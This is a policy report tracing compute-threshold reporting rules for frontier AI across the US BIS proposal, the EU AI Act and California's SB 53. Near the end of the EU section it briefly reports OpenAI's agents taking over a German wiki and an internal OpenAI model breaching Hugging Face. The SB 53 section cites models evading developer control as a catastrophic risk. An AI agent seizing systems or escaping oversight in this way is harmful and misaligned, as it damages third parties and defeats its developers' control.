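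The think tank also worried about open-source developers, who publish their models' weights. It said that it is often unclear who "owns" or "possesses" an open-source model, and that informal contributors across several countries could not cope with the paperwork. But under the draft, contributors would have had to report only if they conducted a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster. Only well-funded companies can afford either, so the rule would have covered large companies that publish their weights but not hobbyists. Such a company could answer the question about possession by saying that the weights are public.

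### What safety organisations wanted added

Groups concerned about dangerous AI mostly welcomed the proposal but asked for more, and several wanted reports between the quarterly dates. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, proposed in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) that companies report unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week of discovering them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a similar request in its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) and suggested tying the frequency of reports to the typical length of a large run. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, raised the issue of sudden breakthroughs in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*.

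Under the proposed quarterly schedule, a company that discovered on 20 July that its model could find serious software vulnerabilities would not have had to report again until 15 October, 87 days later. Chaudhry's definition of unforeseen behaviour would have been hard to enforce. It covered capabilities nobody would reasonably expect from the planned activity, and a company could nearly always claim that it had half expected a result. A list of specific capabilities, each with a one-week deadline, would have been easier to enforce.

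Chaudhry also wanted BIS to receive the raw data from red-team tests, including results testers had dismissed as flukes. Companies usually report averages, and an average can hide a one-in-a-thousand answer that gives someone a workable route to a weapon. He also asked for anonymised profiles of the testers, since a test for biological dangers shows little if no biologist took part. Both requests fitted the rule's question on red-teaming, so BIS could have added them to the questionnaire without changing the regulation. But they would have increased the burden that trade associations were complaining about and the damage a leak could do.

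Other requests went well beyond the proposal. The Future of Life Institute wanted a registry of the advanced chips in large US clusters, reports from chip-makers on big sales, and eventually mechanisms in the chips to confirm their location and use. These measures would have given BIS an independent way to check the figures companies sent, which it lacked. They would also have put duties on chip-makers that had no reason to comment in September 2024, so BIS would probably have had to issue a new proposal.

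Both supporters and opponents of the rule thought its legal basis could be firmer. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market group, called on BIS to withdraw the rule as an abuse of the Defense Production Act. The Center for AI Policy supported the rule and urged Congress to authorise it explicitly. After reading the comments, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) concluded that a court challenge was unlikely and that the reporting requirements would remain unless the next administration scrapped the rule.

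### What a final rule still needed

Federal agencies normally make rules under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the Defense Production Act exempts regulations issued under it from that law. Section 709 of the Defense Production Act instead requires agencies to allow at least 30 days for public comment, the period BIS chose, and to respond to the comments in writing when they publish the final rule.

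After 11 October, BIS had to read the comments, decide on changes and write its responses. It had classed the proposal as a significant regulatory action, so it also had to send the final text for White House review, which can take up to 90 days. A full 90-day review would have left BIS 11 days for everything else before the change of president.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Order to survey | 30 October 2023 to 26 January 2024 | 88 |
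| Survey to proposal | 26 January to 11 September 2024 | 229 |
| Comment period | 11 September to 11 October 2024 | 30 |
| Close of comments to revocation | 11 October 2024 to 20 January 2025 | 101 |

The order was in force for 448 days, and just over half of them passed between BIS's survey and its proposal. BIS does not explain the gap in these documents. Some of the time must have gone to collecting and reading the survey answers, and some to White House review of the draft. Proposing the rule in May would have given BIS about four more months to finish it. To collect even one round of notices, on 15 January 2025, before the order was revoked, BIS would have had to publish the final rule within 96 days of closing the comments, and sooner if it gave companies time to prepare.

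### The faster route BIS took for exports

In the same months, BIS was preparing a much larger measure through a quicker procedure. The AI Diffusion Rule, dated 13 January 2025, controlled exports of AI chips and of the most powerful models. According to the summary in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, it sorted countries into tiers and set an adjustable compute threshold for the models it covered. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which becomes law before the agency takes comments. It could do so because the export control statute exempts such rules from the usual duty to consult in advance.

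Industry groups objected to the procedure. SIIA's *AI Export Control IFR Coalition Letter* (2024), dated 20 December 2024, did so before the rule came out and doubted that BIS had the staff to run it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, or SIA (2025), pointed out that companies had to comply from 15 May 2025, the day the comment period ended. BIS could not have considered the last comments before the duties began.

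BIS had a narrower version of this option for reporting. Section 709 lets an agency skip prior comment for a temporary regulation if it finds "urgent and compelling circumstances", although it must still take comments for 30 days before making the regulation final. If BIS had issued a temporary rule in September 2024, it could have received its first notices on 15 October. But it would have had to explain why reporting was urgent when, by its own account, virtually no existing model had crossed the threshold.

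Finishing the reporting rule sooner would not have guaranteed its survival either. In May 2025, before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, Commerce announced by press release that it was rescinding it. That method later came into question. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, issued a decision on whether the rescission was subject to the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. Senator Elizabeth Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026). The new administration could stop the reporting proposal by taking no action on it, whereas an agency has to rescind a final rule and may be questioned about whether it did so properly.

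### What the revocation ended

Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of President Biden's orders. This ended the instruction to Commerce to require reports. It did not repeal any reporting regulation, because BIS had never finished one. It also left in place section 705 and the 2012 order that had delegated the power to Commerce, so BIS could still have sent AI companies another mandatory survey.

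The revocation did not undo the January 2024 survey either. The companies had already answered, and the law's confidentiality rules still protected their answers. BIS's 2025 renewal filing lists a frontier AI assessment among past surveys, which suggests that the agency considered the survey finished. Whether the questionnaire asked for later updates is not public. If it did not, companies that had answered in full had probably owed the government nothing further since 2024. The revocation therefore cancelled a system that BIS was still building, and it may not have interrupted any reporting.

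Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179. It required White House advisers to review all agency actions taken under the revoked order and identify any that conflicted with the new policy of promoting American dominance in AI. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed. The survey and the proposal both fell within the review, but the order did not require the reviewers to publish their findings.

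It is unclear whether BIS ever formally withdrew the proposal. FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231*, in a copy from February 2026, lists only the September 2024 proposal, with no final rule or withdrawal. This is weak evidence, because the docket number seems to encode the date 5 September 2024, and BIS could have given a later notice a different one. A better test would be to look up the rule's identification number, RIN 0694-AJ55, in the Unified Agenda, the government's regular list of planned rules. That number stays the same throughout a rulemaking, and the Agenda would show whether BIS had marked the proposal as withdrawn.

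A proposed rule has no legal force, whether or not the agency withdraws it. A later administration that wanted quarterly reports would probably have to propose them again, because the old draft cites the revoked order as part of its authority and the comments on it date from 2024.

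## December 2023 to December 2026: notifying the European Commission at 10^25 operations

The European Union took much longer than the United States to make developers report, but its reporting requirement is still in force. Negotiators agreed on the AI Act on 8 December 2023, less than six weeks after President Biden signed his order. Developers have had to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 operations since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them for failing to since 2 August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have said how many notifications it has received, when the first one came or who sent it.

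### How the AI Act acquired a compute threshold

The Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021 without any compute threshold. The proposal regulated uses of AI. It banned a few, set requirements for "high-risk" ones such as sorting job applications, and left most others alone. A model that customers can put to almost any use fits badly into these categories, because its developer can't say which one applies.

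The Council, which represents the member states, added general-purpose systems to its version of the AI Act in December 2022. The European Parliament went further in June 2023, when ChatGPT was already in wide use, and proposed duties for developers of "foundation models" of every size. Neither version used compute to decide who was covered. In the autumn, the negotiators moved towards light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most powerful. France, Germany and Italy objected in November, preferring that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The December agreement kept binding duties but reserved the heavier ones for models with "systemic risk", so the negotiators needed a test that a company could apply to its own model.

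The negotiators do not seem to have published their reasons for choosing 10^25, but the number is consistent with an attempt to cover the best models of 2023 and few others. After the deal, the Commission said that the threshold captured OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. If the EU had used the American figure of 10^26, the heavier duties would have applied to virtually nobody at first. The experts who later drafted safety commitments for the Act also recalled, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that the threshold covered a handful of models when the Act passed.

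Because a threshold set to match one year's models would become outdated, the legislators let the Commission change it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The notification duty changed very little after the deal. The text that member states' ambassadors endorsed on 2 February 2024 already included the two-week deadline, so companies could read the requirement 18 months before it applied.

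### What Articles 51 and 52 require

The Act calls the responsible company the provider. This is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Its location does not matter, so the duties reach OpenAI and DeepSeek as well as France's Mistral. The procedure has six parts:

1. A model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations.
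2. The provider notifies the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider knows that it will.
3. The provider may argue in its notification that this particular model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.
4. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument and gives reasons.
5. The Commission can also designate a model itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.
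6. The Commission publishes a list of the models in the class and keeps it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

For now, compute is almost the only trigger for a notification. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) name just one other, a large modification of a model already in the class. If a provider matched the best models in the world with only 8 × 10^24 operations, its model would belong to the class and the provider would have to meet the safety duties. On the Commission's reading, though, the provider would not have to notify anyone, and the Commission would have to find the model and designate it.

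Designation was meant for such cases. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria. A designated provider must meet the heavier duties from the day the Commission informs it, and can ask for a reassessment after six months. A provider that crossed the threshold and did not notify the Commission is worse off, because its duties began when it crossed and it also risks a fine.

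Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million cap applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. For a missing notification, a start-up with turnover of €100 million could owe up to €15 million, and a company with turnover of €50 billion could owe up to €1.5 billion.

A provider that objects to its classification bears the burden of proof and must base its case on the model's capabilities, using benchmark results or, if the model is unfinished, forecasts. Safeguards do not help its case, because the Commission treats a dangerous model as dangerous however good its safeguards are. Objecting does not suspend any of the provider's duties. Before rejecting an objection, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision and gives it a chance to reply.

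The procedure for contesting a model's classification is likely to matter more as models grow. Under the Act, the Commission compares each model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so a provider that trains a model with 1.5 × 10^25 operations in late 2026 has a fair case that its model isn't among them. The Commission says it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. But every such provider still has to notify the Commission and argue its case, and the Commission has to answer each one. Article 52 sets no deadline for its answer or for the first publication of the list.

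### Which operations count

The Act left most questions about counting to the Commission. Its general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities before release:

| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not have to count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
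| Training any models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training the parent model in distillation |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. Under the guidelines, the compute from later stages is also added to that of the main run, a question BIS had left open in its draft. The Commission adds it because it treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run through all the provider's later work on it.

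The exclusion for distillation is the most generous. In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate another, usually larger one. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^24 operations to generate private training text with a parent model trained with 5 × 10^25, then uses 6 × 10^24 to train a smaller model on that text. The count for the smaller model is 8 × 10^24, below the threshold, although the model may perform nearly as well as its parent. If the same company made both, the smaller one might count as a later stage of the parent. The guidelines mention distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to say where a model begins and ends, but they don't resolve this case.

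The two-week limit can remove most of the advance notice that an early estimate would give. A provider that settles its estimate on 1 March and starts training on 10 March has until 15 March to notify. On the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier example, the model would pass 10^25 on 13 March. The Act requires notification "without delay", so the provider would be breaking the law if it could have notified sooner, but that is hard to prove. The Commission gets much advance notice only from providers that settle their plans several weeks ahead or report promptly.

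Under the Commission's test, a company that modifies another developer's model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, that is 2 × 10^25. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the model is in the systemic-risk class, the threshold drops to a third of the legal threshold of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 operations to modify this model therefore has to notify only if it can't find out or estimate the original figure. The Commission expects few modifiers to reach either threshold at present.

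The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them, so few providers are likely to count operations differently.

### When each stage began

| Milestone | Date | Days after the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision (political agreement) | 8 December 2023 | 0 |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 237 |
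| First binding duty | 2 August 2025 | 603 |
| Working channel | by August 2025 | about 600 |
| Last day for the first notifications | 16 August 2025 | 617 |
| First report received | not public | |
| Power to enforce | 2 August 2026 | 968 |
| Duties for models already on the market | 2 August 2027 | 1,333 |

Three-quarters of the 968 days were a deliberate delay. Legislators wrote into the Act one year of waiting before the duties applied and a second before the fines did. Final drafting, votes and publication took the other 237 days.

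The first notifications were due two weeks after the duties began. The Commission expected one from every provider that had trained, was training or planned to train a model above the threshold that it meant to release in the EU after 2 August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. If GPT-5 is above the threshold, as most observers assume, the Commission should have received a notification by 16 August.

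Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These models include Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 4 × 10^25 operations, and GPT-4, which the threshold was partly meant to cover. Some of them will have left the market before their providers have to comply. The later deadline may also cover more than legislators intended, because the Commission applies it to a model's whole lifecycle, including later development by the same provider. A provider that released a model in July 2025 and has improved it since could argue that it has until 2027, at least as long as it starts no new main training run.

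### What had to be ready, and what came late

The Commission set up the AI Office in early 2024. The Office then had to produce the guidelines and the Code of Practice before August 2025. The Code is a voluntary set of commitments, drafted by independent experts, that a provider can follow to show that it complies with the Act.

The Act required the Code by 2 May 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, released in March, left one more drafting round. The Commission published the final version on 10 July, 69 days late and 23 days before the duties began. The Commission and the member states still had to assess whether the Code was adequate, and they confirmed that it was on 1 August, the day before the duties took effect.

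The guidelines were delayed by less. The Commission's consultation paper, archived by the European digital policy group Open Future (2025), gave May or June as the expected publication date. The consultation ran until 22 May, member states saw a draft on 30 June, and the Commission published the guidelines on 18 July. Providers then had 29 days to learn the counting rules before the first notifications were due. The law firm Steptoe noted in August 2025 that the AI Office had published several of its documents only a few days before the deadline.

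Little of this should have delayed a notification. The Code mainly concerns the safety duties, and a provider can report a compute figure and its method without having read the Code. The guidelines mattered more, because a provider near the threshold needed to know whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. A provider of a model at 10^26 would have had to notify regardless of the counting rules.

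Providers first sent notifications to a dedicated mailbox. On the page that SCAI copied in 2025, the Commission now tells them to submit documents through EU SEND, a platform that keeps the content confidential and confirms who sent it. American trade associations had asked BIS for something similar in 2024. Providers also use EU SEND to report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model. They had to report these from August 2025 too, but the Commission did not publish its template for the reports until November, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

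The Commission also needed rules for its own procedures. In *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, Bertuzzi (2026), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, described an internal document from February 2026 that listed these rules among the year's priorities and moved the criteria for designating systemic-risk models down the list. The Commission has since issued a regulation on how it opens and closes proceedings that could end in a fine, which covers the provider's right to reply to preliminary findings. Lowering the priority of the designation criteria may have had little effect so far, since the Commission can already use the criteria in the Act. But it leaves providers of capable models below 10^25 operations less sure what might lead to a designation.

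After Anthropic's Mythos model prompted questions about the EU's technical capacity, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Commission was still expanding its staff just before its enforcement powers began on 2 August. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

### Calls for a pause, and the Omnibus

On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published an open letter asking for a two-year pause on the high-risk rules and on the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to start in 30 days. Their complaint about preparation was reasonable, because the Code was two months overdue and the guidelines were not yet out. The Commission refused the next day. Two weeks later Meta declined to sign the Code, as PPC Land reported, though this did not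 release it from the Act. The Commission says that providers who don't follow the Code may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

Industry did get a delay for high-risk systems. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moves the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of a regulated product (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Those rules depend on technical standards and other support tools that were not ready. A Council of the EU paper links the proposed delay to the availability of these standards and tools, and covers only the high-risk rules.

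The Omnibus appears to have left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 52* page, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026, labels anything the Omnibus added or amended, and the notification procedure has no such label. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* confirms that enforcement for these models started on 2 August 2026, as planned. The later date for older models also seems unchanged, since researchers who checked compliance that month still set aside models with a 2027 deadline.

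When the Commission proposed the Omnibus, the general-purpose duties had applied for three months, so a delay could only have postponed the fines or suspended duties that companies were already supposed to be meeting.

### What the Commission has received

The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that the AI Office has received information from providers since 2025 and has held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, and that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. It mentions the duty to notify but doesn't give the number of notifications or any names or dates. Some notifications have probably arrived, since the Office was in regular contact with most of the companies concerned.

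Outsiders can only guess at the number of notifications. The Code's safety chapter was drafted on the assumption that between 5 and 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. But a provider has to notify for each model, and in April 2026 Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that he expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months. He reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold and that it had not committed to doing so. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* now describes the threshold as "currently under review".

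There also seems to be no public list of systemic-risk models, and no public record of any designation or dispute over a classification. Protecting trade secrets would justify leaving an unreleased model off the list, because its name alone could reveal a company's plans. It is a weaker reason for leaving off a flagship model that anyone can use and that is widely assumed to be above the threshold. The Commission could publish the names without the compute figures.

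The Commission sometimes confirms receiving a report. In September 2026 it said that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. The report fell under Article 55, which covers safety duties, so it is little evidence of how notifications worked, but it shows that the reporting system was working by then. The Next Web points out that outside researchers, rather than OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered the takeover.

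The same article raises a problem that also affects notification. The safety duties apply once a provider places a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for a separate breach, of the AI company Hugging Face, was an internal research model it had never released. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before release. The Commission asks for early notification where a provider plans to release the model, so a company that trains one above 10^25 operations purely for its own research may not have to notify the Commission. It would have to if it used the model internally for work essential to a product or service it sells to others. The 2023 US order covered any training above the threshold, whatever the company meant to do with the model.

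### The information requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, 22 days after its new powers began, according to Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law-firm article on Mondaq, gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because on 26 August *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesman saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

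The accounts also differ on who was asked what. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises a report by the news outlet Euractiv, there were two sets:

- Developers of some of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release.
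- More than 30 companies had to explain how they follow copyright rules and summarise their training data.

Mondaq also reports that the second group had not published detailed summaries or taken part in the informal dialogues. According to Borak, the 30 companies were asked about safety and security too. Mätzler gives the most likely explanation, that all the companies got a common request and those with systemic-risk models got extra questions.

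None of these accounts mentions a question about training compute or a missing notification. But Mätzler says the requests show that the Office expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. A company that answered as an ordinary provider would in effect be stating that its model was below the threshold or was otherwise not classed as posing systemic risk, and the Office could hold it to that answer.

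Mätzler notes that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company can ignore a simple request about AI systems and risks a fine only if it replies with wrong information. For general-purpose models, the Commission relies on Article 91, which lets it require documents, and Article 101 provides for fines if a provider does not comply. The recipients therefore probably had to answer despite the title.

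The Commission has not named the providers that received the requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral, and none had replied by the time it published. The Ukrainian site Kurs reported in *More than 30 AI companies were covered* that the Commission confirmed recent contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity but would not say whether either was on the list.

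By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request is not a finding of wrongdoing, and no fine or formal finding of a breach seems to have become public by early December.

### Was the year without fines necessary?

The Commission's guidelines justify the staged start on the grounds that providers might need time to adapt their procedures and that outside model evaluators were still developing their methods. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office treated signatories who did not fully follow the Code in the first year as acting in good faith. The Office also used that year to build its enforcement teams and procedures. Although it can now issue fines, it says it prefers to check compliance through the informal dialogues.

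The evidence from that year suggests that many providers waited until they had to comply. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi 2026). The public summary of training data is the best test, because anyone can check whether it exists. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summaries for GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's latest models four months after the duty began. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026 and estimated that about 20 were missing. It also noted that many more providers had published theirs by the time enforcement began.

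Providers may have complied better with the duty to notify than with the duty to publish a summary of their training data, though nobody outside the Commission can check. Notifying costs a provider almost nothing and the notice stays confidential, whereas a summary can invite copyright claims.

Without these powers, the Commission also could not require companies to give it access to models. When Anthropic was under pressure to let EU institutions examine Mythos, a Commission spokesman could only say that the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once its powers began in August 2026 (IAPP). OpenAI had voluntarily offered access to one of its new models, but until August the Commission depended on companies choosing to cooperate.

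The argument for allowing time to prepare is strongest for fines and model evaluations, which need trained staff and fair procedures. It is much weaker for notification, which involves little more than a single number, and for basic questions to companies. BIS issued a far longer questionnaire in 88 days, although it had an existing law and an experienced survey office. Legislators could have let the Commission demand information starting in August 2025 and delayed fines for breaches of the safety duties until 2026.

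From the start, the Commission could designate a model whose provider had failed to notify, but it could not yet fine the provider. According to its guidelines, it will fine providers who are "not fully compliant" on 2 August 2026. A provider that owed its notification on 16 August 2025 and sent it on 1 August 2026 would have been 350 days late, and under that wording it would probably have paid no fine.

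## September 2024 to December 2026: California's disclosure law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect 94 days later, on 1 January 2026. The EU took 603 days to go from political agreement to binding duties. Like the 2023 US order, the California law covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, but it mostly requires them to publish documents they write themselves. It does not require them to report training runs to the state. The state receives some other reports in confidence, and after almost a year there seems to be no public count of them.

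### The bill Newsom vetoed

SB 53 was California's second attempt. On 29 September 2024, exactly a year before he signed SB 53, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and at a cost of more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's hardware price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, a model could have passed the compute threshold and still fallen outside the bill.

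SB 1047 would have imposed much heavier duties than SB 53. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The developer would also have had to test the model before release, hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, publish a redacted version of the protocol and send the Attorney General a copy before training began. That last requirement is the closest California has come to requiring advance notice of training runs. The filing would not have described the run, but a new developer's first protocol would have strongly suggested that one was coming.

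CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. CCIA is a trade association with an interest in that explanation, but Newsom's own doubts about thresholds support it. Critics also argued that a threshold nobody could update with other measures would eventually cover routine models and miss smaller, more efficient ones with dangerous abilities.

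### From the working group to the signature

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, to propose what he called workable guardrails (Maginative, *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*). Bommasani and colleagues published the group's final report on 17 June 2025. Its central principle was "trust but verify", or relying on companies to describe their own safety practices while giving outsiders ways to check them.

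Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a smaller bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 9 July, 22 days after the working group reported, he announced amendments that added disclosure duties for the largest AI companies (Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed the bill 82 days later, and the duties became binding 176 days after the July announcement.

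Under the July version of SB 53, reports of safety incidents went to the Attorney General. In the final version they go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. A California Assembly committee analysis already describes that arrangement. Cal OES is a sensible place for an urgent report, but the Attorney General, who can sue over missing reports, no longer receives them directly. SB 53 allows but does not require Cal OES to pass reports to other state agencies. One clause still lets "the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services" forward incident reports. The mention of the Attorney General may be left over from the July version, or legislators may have expected both offices to hold the reports.

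*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* (Jacobs) reported that legislators worked with the governor's office and the major companies to address industry concerns. Anthropic openly supported the resulting bill, and OpenAI and Meta were positive about it. The Chamber of Progress, a lobbying group, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were more critical.

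### Who has to do what

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Who bears it | When | Where it goes |
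|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | every frontier developer | at or before the release of a new or substantially modified model | the developer's website |
| Critical safety incident report | every frontier developer | within 15 days of discovery | Cal OES |
| Warning of imminent risk of death or serious injury | every frontier developer | within 24 hours | a suitable authority, such as the police |
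| Safety framework | large frontier developers | from 1 January 2026, with a yearly review | the developer's website |
| Summary of risk from internal use | large frontier developers | every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Cal OES |

The basic transparency report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with the developer's website and contact details. A large developer also summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Any developer can include all this in a system card, which many companies already publish with a new model.

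"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The safety framework explains how the company assesses and limits these risks, including those from its own use of unreleased models.

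A company must send its internal-use summaries every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it specifies to Cal OES in writing. The law does not define "reasonable" or require Cal OES to approve the schedule. If a company chose to report once a year, Cal OES would have no express power to refuse.

SB 53 counts the operations used in fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training through rewards) and other material modifications, as well as those used in the original run. BIS had left this point open in its 2024 draft. A developer who uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the main run and 2 × 10^25 on fine-tuning has therefore trained a frontier model.

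The text is less clear when one company modifies another's model. Suppose a start-up uses 10^23 operations to adapt an open model that its developer trained with 2 × 10^26. The adapted model seems to be a frontier model, because the combined total is above the threshold. But a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold, and the start-up has used far less, so it probably has no obligations under the law. The EU's one-third rule covers this case more explicitly.

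The revenue test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A company that earned $400 million in 2025 and $2 billion in 2026 would not count as large until 1 January 2027, whatever it trained in the meantime. Until then it would have to produce a transparency report and incident reports, but not a framework or internal-use summaries.

SB 53's fines apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one would face no penalty. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fines, which are capped at $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that cap is 0.2% of revenue. The EU can fine a company of that size up to 3%.

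### No notice of training runs

None of these duties requires a developer to report that it is training a model or plans to. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. From that day it has to report critical safety incidents, but it does not have to tell anyone that it has become a frontier developer.

For the June run in the BIS example, the company's first notice under BIS's proposal would have been due eight weeks before training began. If the company releases the model on 20 October, the first document SB 53 requires it to publish about the model is due that day, 132 days after training began and 99 days after the run passed 10^26 operations.

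Cal OES might learn of the model earlier if the company is large and uses it internally before release, because an internal-use summary could mention it. Much or all of the training would still be finished by then. The summary has to cover only the risk assessments the company has made, not its training plans.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to report a compute figure either. They count their own operations to determine whether the law applies to them, and they don't have to disclose the result. A developer that miscounted, or claimed to be just under 10^26, would send the state nothing to check. The EU at least receives an estimate and the method behind it.

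### Why it could start so quickly

SB 53 names no start date for its main duties, so they took effect under the default rule in California's constitution, which brings an ordinary statute into force on 1 January after its enactment. The 94 days between enactment and that date therefore reflect the legislative calendar, not an estimate of how long companies would need.

Companies could meet that date because the state left the content of their safety frameworks to them. The law lists ten topics a framework must address, including risk thresholds, the security of model weights and the use of third-party evaluators. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A framework that discloses little use of outside evaluators would satisfy the law as well as one that describes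 heavy use. No agency had to write anything like the EU's Code of Practice, which was 69 days late.

Most large developers also had a safety framework to build on. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind had one by May 2024. The legislature's findings describe publishing such frameworks as an existing industry best practice that not all developers follow consistently. For these companies, the main change on 1 January 2026 was that breaking their own framework became illegal.

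The law's duties also bind companies directly, without an implementing rule like the one BIS never finished. The only regulations its reporting provisions mention are optional ones that would let Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports. The state had to set up only two channels, one for incident reports and one for the internal-use summaries.

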